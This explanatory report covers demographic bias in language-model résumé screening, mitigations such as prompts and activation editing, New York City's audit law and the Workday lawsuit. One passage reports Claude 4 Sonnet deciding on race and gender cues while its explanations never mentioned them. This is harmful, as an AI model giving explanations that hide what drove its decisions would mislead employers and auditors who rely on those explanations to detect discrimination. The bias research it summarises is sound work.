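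Descriptive wording also remains a source of bias. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, names, titles and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gender gap wherever their effect was detectable, and male-coded and female-coded descriptions accounted for the rest.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested how models use the cues that remain after redaction. Its 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore had no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one ethnic group and gender. Models inferred both traits almost perfectly. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while the other details revealed gender. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally ranked highest and those with Malay or Indian markers lowest.

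Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found that models could infer an applicant's background, but the models' scores hardly changed. Language may explain the difference, because all of Chen and Xiao's résumés listed only English. In the Singapore study, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested, even when the résumés differed only in the stated language. That study's markers were deliberately stereotyped, however, so the gaps are not estimates of what happens to real applicants. Deleting all such details can also remove evidence of ability, such as a second language or a robotics club.

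### Telling the model not to discriminate

An early experiment suggested that a sentence or two in the prompt might be enough to make a model treat groups alike. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, including job offers, loans and visas. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender and recorded the probability *p* that Claude 2.0 would output "yes".

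The discrimination score is the difference between a person's log odds of getting a yes and those of a 60-year-old White man, where the log odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and *p* is the probability of a yes. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. Without safeguards, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60.

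The researchers then added various statements to the prompt. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to decide as if the protected traits had been removed from the profile. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. To check that the model had not simply begun to give everyone the same answer, the researchers compared its new decisions with the old ones and found a correlation of about 92%.

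Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that their profiles were only a paragraph long and that longer documents might change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions on real résumés for IT jobs. They averaged the results across the instructions, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of principles. With a simple prompt, racial gaps in four open models were no more than about 2 percentage points.

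Next the researchers added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Models also favoured women, generally by less. Gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

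Asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This was not apparent from the models' reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the demographic cues, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for a rationale slightly increased disparities on average, though the effect varied by model.

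The simple test may have looked reassuring partly because the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. In the realistic setting, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. An employer that plans to interview one applicant in ten should test its instructions at that acceptance rate.

Instructions can also increase bias. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, told Google's small Gemma 2B model not to discriminate, and its measured racial bias in hiring more than doubled. More emphatic wording made the model reject everyone, which closed the racial gap in the way Tamkin and colleagues had tried to rule out.

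Such a small model is a poor guide to current ones, but Hoffstedde and colleagues got a discouraging result with newer models too. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced women's average advantage only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. They tried only one wording. An instruction is easy to add, but given the evidence since 2023, an employer has little reason to rely on one it has not tested in its own full prompt.

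### Training the model further

Further training does not always have the intended effect. Wang and colleagues traced the tilt towards women and Black candidates to the final stage of training. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier suggested two possible reasons for it. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the wider public, or the model may have over-generalised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses the gaps in OpenAI's models to suggest that newer training methods may be correcting the tilt, but it compares only one model each from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

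A model can also learn to make equal decisions while still encoding race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, yet the difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions grew through most of its layers. Adding a magnified version of that difference to the middle layers could, in some cases, reverse nearly all decisions. Pushing applications with White names towards the pattern for Black names had a strong effect, while the opposite push had little. In another model, Qwen2.5, pushing applications with Black names towards the pattern for White names had the stronger effect.

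These interventions multiplied the average difference by up to 40, so they show that the hidden information can affect decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. A more practical concern is that the model's fairness is easy to undo. Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. They did this on purpose, but a deployer that adapts a model to its own data has good reason to repeat the audit afterwards.

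### Editing the signals for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralise race and gender inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A trait such as gender often corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of those numbers. The edit has four steps:

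1. Run the model on artificial profiles that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation so that a few large ones do not dominate, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find where the two averages lie along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
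4. As the model reads a real application, move the activations *v* of every token to that midpoint.

For a single trait, the last step is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The edit moves each activation's value along the race direction to the midpoint between the average for White applicants and the average for Black applicants. If those averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so the edit lowers a value of 5 by 1 and raises a value of 3 by 1. Anything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks make this correction for race and gender in every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

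In the realistic tests, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. The edit's drawbacks varied by model. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic tests.

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Candidates accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
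| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit probably made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset the pass mark. The model's overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, but closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would add only 6. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which seems doubtful for this model.

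The edit also reduced bias from a cue that redaction would usually leave in. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates despite the anti-bias instructions. Across this test and one of highly selective hiring, gaps reached 7.6 points before the edit and were typically below 2.5 after it, even though the race direction came from a separate set of artificial profiles. An employer could therefore keep the college on the résumé and still reduce the effect of its racial associations.

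Nguyen and Tan averaged out the representation of race in Gemma 2B and cut its bias by 37% to 57%, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt format. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, which may be why their edit generalized better.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested subtler cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a piece of youth slang, in conversations that ended with a request for film recommendations. Telling the model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping, and removing the model's internal signal of the user's demographics often worked better. But whether they could remove the influence of one trait without disturbing another depended on the model and the trait. Because the study tested film recommendations rather than hiring decisions, it is only indirect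 evidence about résumés.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a trait can be entangled with content the task needs. For example, an edit that suppresses gender might also weaken the evidence of a midwife's experience. The paper also warns that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, in models with at most 27 billion parameters. The method also needs direct access to the model, so an employer that rents a commercial model can use it only if the developer provides it.

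### Why equal treatment can leave unequal selection rates

Even a perfect edit would guarantee only that applicants who differ solely in race or gender get the same result. Selection rates can still differ between groups if one group is more likely to have something that improves an applicant's chances. Suppose a model shortlists 70% of applicants who have a professional certificate and 30% of those who don't. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have the certificate, the model shortlists 62% of A and 46% of B, an impact ratio of 0.74.

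Matched pairs hide this disparity. *PopResume* (2026) criticises inserting identity cues into résumés because it breaks the natural relationship between group membership and the rest of the résumé. The employer can stop counting the certificate if the job doesn't require it. Another option is to change a model's training data, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted the data for a welfare-fraud model.

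*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* found the same pattern in real applications when it compared nine general models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. All four of its authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score. They used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software had already removed names and other personal details, and the sample prompt told the general models not to judge candidates on protected traits. Even so, the lowest racial impact ratio was between 0.64 and 0.81 for the general models, compared with 0.96 for Match Score. Match Score was also better at predicting which candidates had succeeded, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 for the best general models.

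These ratios do not prove that the general models treated similar people differently, because the applicants had different experience and sought different jobs. The ratios also do not always reflect a gap between Black and White applicants. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants. The model rated 59% of Native American applicants and 77% of Asian applicants at or above the cutoff. The rates for Black and White applicants were 66% and 69%.

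The accuracy test gave Match Score an advantage because it had learned from earlier hiring data, while the general models received no examples. If recruiters saw its ratings when they chose whom to interview, the measure of success partly reflects those ratings. A model trained for hiring could plausibly be both fairer and more accurate than a general one, but someone without a stake in the product should repeat the comparison with current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a reason for independent checks: Raghavan and colleagues found in 2020 that vendors of hiring tools often failed to substantiate their claims about reducing bias.

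## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The test is an outcome audit, normally based on the tool's past results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial software. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, after two delays.

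### What employers have to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer then publishes a summary that includes the source of the data and, for each category, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio.

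Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They must give this notice at least 10 business days before using the tool, but a general statement on the careers page is enough, so many applicants may never see it. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes this as a right to "opt out", but Wright and colleagues point out that an employer need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one.

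The New York City Administrative Code sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, which affects what employers publish.

An auditor doesn't count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the department doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product and coordinate the data collection. Only the employer must make sure that an audit has taken place, even though most employers rent their tools and usually cannot inspect the model or its training data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing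 Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

### How a language model can fall outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, which interpret "substantially" narrowly, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies solely on a simplified output such as a score, tag or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

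Suppose an employer's language model reads each résumé, writes a summary and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the employer automatically rejects everyone below 60, it relies solely on the score and needs an audit. But it could keep the same model and argue that the law no longer applies after one of these changes:

- **Equal weights.** The employer counts the score equally with a recruiter's rating and a skills test, so the score no longer outweighs the others. If recruiters rate nearly everyone 7 or 8 and most applicants pass the test, the score will still decide who gets an interview.
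- **Summaries only.** The employer drops the score and keeps the summary. A paragraph of prose is arguably not a simplified output, although its tone can influence the recruiter who reads it.
- **Extraction only.** The city's rule, as the legal database AGORA reproduces it, excludes tools that translate or transcribe existing text, for example by converting a résumé from a PDF. An employer might claim the same exemption for a model that rewrites résumés as structured fields, even though such a model can lose a qualification along the way.
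- **Outreach.** The employer uses the model to search a résumé bank and invite people to apply. The department does not treat people as candidates until they have applied for a specific position.

The department or a court might reject some of these arguments, but the employer first decides whether it needs an audit. Two employers can use the same model and have different obligations. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would cover the equally weighted score, but probably not a model that writes only summaries.

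### A complete audit on invented data

Suppose the employer keeps the score and hires an auditor. Over the past year, 1,060 people applied, and 60 of them did not state their race or sex. The auditor is not allowed to infer the missing details, so the summary gives only the number of people in the unknown category. The other 1,000 applicants are White, Black, Asian or Native American, though a real audit would use the full list of federal categories.

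If a tool selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, quote from the city's rules. It is the share of a category's members who score above the median of the whole sample. The calculation has four steps:

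1. Find the median of all 1,000 scores. Here it is 64, and 500 people score above it.
2. In each category, divide the number of people above 64 by the number of applicants. This gives the scoring rate.
3. Divide each scoring rate by the highest rate in the same set of categories. This gives the impact ratio.
4. Do this separately for sex, for race, and for race and sex combined.

| Category | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
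|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 537 | 289 | 53.8% | 1.00 |
| Women | 463 | 211 | 45.6% | 0.85 |
| White | 550 | 290 | 52.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 240 | 108 | 45.0% | 0.85 |
| Asian | 198 | 98 | 49.5% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 12 | 4 | 33.3% | 0.63 |
| White men | 300 | 165 | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 125 | 50.0% | 0.91 |
| Black men | 120 | 66 | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 120 | 42 | 35.0% | 0.64 |
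| Asian men | 110 | 55 | 50.0% | 0.91 |
| Asian women | 88 | 43 | 48.9% | 0.89 |

Women and Black applicants as groups each have a ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, but the ratio for Black women is 35.0 ÷ 55.0 = 0.64. The separate comparisons by sex and by race don't show this, because Black men score as well as White men and most of the women are White or Asian. The combined categories do show it, and they are probably the most useful part of the city's method.

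The Native American applicants, seven men and five women, make up 1.2% of the sample. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the sample, so the published table doesn't have to include their ratio of 0.63.

After publishing the table, the employer may keep using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, and the department confirms that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a ratio of 0.64 could be evidence in a lawsuit, but the department does not enforce those laws.

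The scoring rate also has a weakness, because it compares groups at the middle of the ranking, while employers usually choose from the top. Suppose recruiters interview the 100 highest scorers, who include 45 of the 300 White men and 9 of the 120 Black men. The chance of an interview is then 15% for White men and 7.5% for Black men, a ratio of 0.50, compared with 1.00 in the audit.

### What the audit leaves out

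The required categories are only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that marks down older graduates or people with long medical absences can get perfect ratios. The employer also doesn't have to show that the tool's scores predict who will do the job well. Without that evidence, nobody can tell from a low ratio whether the tool measures something the job requires.

The audits also leave out people who never applied. If software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, many women lose their chance to apply before the audit begins, and the ratios for those who did apply may still look fine.

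The 2% rule is meant to prevent misleading figures from small samples, but it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. An audit can leave out a group of 900 in a pool of 50,000, although 900 people are plenty for a reliable estimate, but it must include a group of four in a pool of 100. A summary of the rules on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, notes that the city's own example tables include a group of four, in which one person changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Across the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had left out 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

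An audit may not reflect the hiring results of the employer that publishes it. An employer may rely on data pooled from many users of the same tool if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The other employers may hire for different jobs, and an employer with 100 applicants and a poor ratio will barely change the average of a pool of 5,000. If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data, and the department has set no requirements for that data.

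The timing of audits is a particular problem for language models. An audit is valid for a year from its date, and the department's guidance doesn't cover what happens if the developer replaces the model during that year. An audit from January may therefore reveal little about the system used to screen applications in October.

### How few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices to applicants as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After reviewing the students' findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

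These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping a bad result private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 claimed that the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

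In a later and broader count, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The published results also included surprisingly few low ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Chance alone would normally produce some. If half of a large comparison group scores above the median, a tool that treats everyone alike will still give a group of 50 people a ratio below 0.8 about 6% of the time. This happens less often in larger samples, which could explain the low count. Selective publication is the most plausible explanation, though nobody has proved it. Several auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had clients that paid for an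 audit and then declined to publish it, and some believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

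The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because complaining was hard. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, and that most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

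Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because the department's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants who received no notice usually cannot know these details, so the most serious violations are the least likely to be reported.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations. But the review may understate the problem, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had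 already published audits and so did not include any that had published none.

The department's weak performance was only partly its own fault. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga described its approach as "education-first".

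The department told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had done little to look for any. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and regular use of the technology office's expertise. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because hardly anyone is able to complain and better handling of complaints therefore achieves little.

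Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department. It listed pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The department therefore has more capacity to enforce Local Law 144 than it had during the Comptroller's review, but this does not show that more employers are complying.

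In *Local Law 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered the city's technology department to study how automated tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. The study does not cover private employers, so it will not fill the gap in knowledge about them.

### Do published audits change what employers do?

Some evidence suggests that the law changed employers' behaviour even without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided automated tools altogether because of it. One company told the Cornell team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues consider this the law's most promising effect, since commissioning an audit requires employers to find out what their software does and ask whether they need it.

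An employer that abandons a tool does not necessarily become fairer, though, because human recruiters take over the work and the law does not require audits of them. An applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 has no comparable figure for the recruiters who would otherwise read the application.

The main argument against the law is that its audits can make tools that nobody has tested properly look fair. A published ratio above 0.8 looks like official clearance, although it may come from other employers' data, describe an earlier model and omit age and disability. An employer with a poor result has good reason to hide it, because a city fine would probably cost less than a lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, calls the law "absolutely toothless" in comments quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources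 professionals.

That verdict is a little too harsh, because some employers did change their behaviour, but the critics have the better evidence. The change is known only from a few employers' own accounts, and nobody has measured whether discrimination fell. The evidence of selective publication is also circumstantial, but it comes from several sources. A favourable audit is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair, and a missing audit is almost no evidence either way.

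Wright and colleagues suggest several changes, including a central register in a standard format and a minimum acceptable ratio. A register would make missing and withdrawn audits much easier to notice. A minimum ratio would attach consequences to the results, but it would also give employers another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them, so it would work only if the law defined the tools more broadly. Protecting employers from lawsuits over results they publish could encourage honesty, but it could also disadvantage the applicants those results might help.

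*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes other states' approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no audits. It lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. Testing could therefore help an employer's defence, whereas in New York publishing the result mainly exposes the employer to claims. But Connecticut employers may still choose not to test, and applicants may never see the results of any tests.

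## The discrimination case against Workday

New York's law relies on employers to publish their own results. Applicants can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a lawsuit can force a company to defend its tool. The most closely watched example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a company that sells employers software for collecting and screening job applications. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern whom applicants can sue, on what grounds and with what evidence.

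### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley filed the complaint on February 21, 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts these details as allegations, which a court takes as true on a motion to dismiss to see whether they would support a claim.

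Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reports that she found that Mobley's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity and that it was unclear whose use of the tools he was challenging. He added details of his applications, and in July 2024 Lin let him proceed with claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability. She reasoned that Workday's platform was plausibly the cause of the rejections, because they came from many employers in different industries that all used it.

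Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but knowing about them is not the same as intending them. Mobley may revive the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

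Not every vendor is an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's seller is not an agent, because its product has no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

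The plaintiffs now challenge three main features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight grades applications from A to D, and Fetch suggests past applicants for open jobs. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

These features appear to be matching tools rather than generative AI. Workday's administrator guide *Concept* (2023) says Candidate Skills Match uses machine learning to calculate similarity. The three features produce labels, grades and suggestions rather than prose. A matching tool can still use a language model to extract skills from a résumé, and Workday's descriptions do not rule that out.

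The distinction matters little for liability, because the district court looked at the function an employer delegates, not the technology. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose language model ranks applicants could be an agent. The outcome is less clear when an employer writes its own prompt for a general-purpose model. The developer may look more like the spreadsheet company, though the employer would remain liable for its own decisions.

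### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim in a collective action, which includes only people who sign up. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020. They are covered only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, then either rejected them automatically or passed the result to the employer.

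Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, because employers make the decisions. Lin answered that taking part in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting people, and that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the claim just by leaving the final decision to a recruiter.

Workday also argued that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. News reports, including *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), often repeat the 1.1 billion figure, which is Workday's own estimate. It counts applications rather than people the AI turned away, and Lin noted that it ignores the limits in the collective's definition.

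Lin later expanded the case to include applicants whom HiredScore's features had assessed. The plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb and Winston Cooks, gave March 7, 2026 as the deadline for joining in *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026). More than 15,000 people joined.

The whole age claim depends on whether job applicants, like employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot. Lin disagreed in 2024 and again in March 2026. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in March that Congress had tried and failed to extend the law to applicants. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the March order unremarkable. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let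 Workday appeal the point immediately. A higher court could still reverse her after years of further work on the case.

### What an applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers workplace discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A disparate-impact claim under it has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

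First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Unequal results are not enough, as an invented example illustrates. An employer interviews 12% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, all of them from among those whom its software labels "strong" or "good". Either the software or the recruiters could be responsible:

| | If the software is the cause | If the recruiters are the cause |
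|---|---|---|
| Black applicants labelled strong or good | 30% | 50% |
| White applicants labelled strong or good | 50% | 50% |
| Interview rate among those Black applicants | 40% | 24% |
| Interview rate among those White applicants | 40% | 40% |
| Overall interview rate, Black applicants | 12% | 12% |
| Overall interview rate, White applicants | 20% | 20% |

A rejected applicant sees the same thing in both cases and can't tell them apart without knowing every applicant's race, label and outcome, and which features the employer had switched on.

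Second, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". To contest this, the applicant needs to know what the score measures and whether people with higher scores did the job better. Employers usually have performance records only for people they hired, so there is little evidence of how well applicants the software ranked low would have done the job.

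Third, even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. The best evidence would come from running past applications through an altered tool, such as one that ignores employment gaps, and checking whether the disparity shrinks without making the tool less accurate. The applicant would need access to the software or to the vendor's own experiments, and an expert to analyse the results.

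Age claims have the same first step, but the employer then has an easier defence. It only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

A plaintiff needs none of this proof at the start. Mobley's pattern of rejections was enough to begin discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The federal government changed its position during the case. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the agency cited guidance on AI and disparate impact that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients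 of federal money, and federal credit regulators removed it from their own rules.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The office reasons that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either. In its view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

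The office would therefore make each step harder for applicants. They would need strong evidence that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would only need to show that the practice rationally served a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed job related. Applicants would then have to prove that their alternative was just as effective, including in cost, and a reasonable dispute about that would count against them. A skills-matching score would almost certainly pass the second step, the employer's justification, even without evidence that it predicts performance.

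One objection is that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and required employers to demonstrate "business necessity", which is hard to read as meaning only that a practice is helpful. Another is that the Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power's history of segregation made intent a serious possibility.

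The disagreement is sharpest over what employers may do when an audit finds a disparity. For example, an employer could drop an unnecessary certificate requirement for everyone, which treats no applicant differently by race. The office considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet the third step in the statute penalises employers for refusing an equally good practice with less disparate impact. An employer that strictly follows the office's reasoning might be afraid to make the change the statute encourages.

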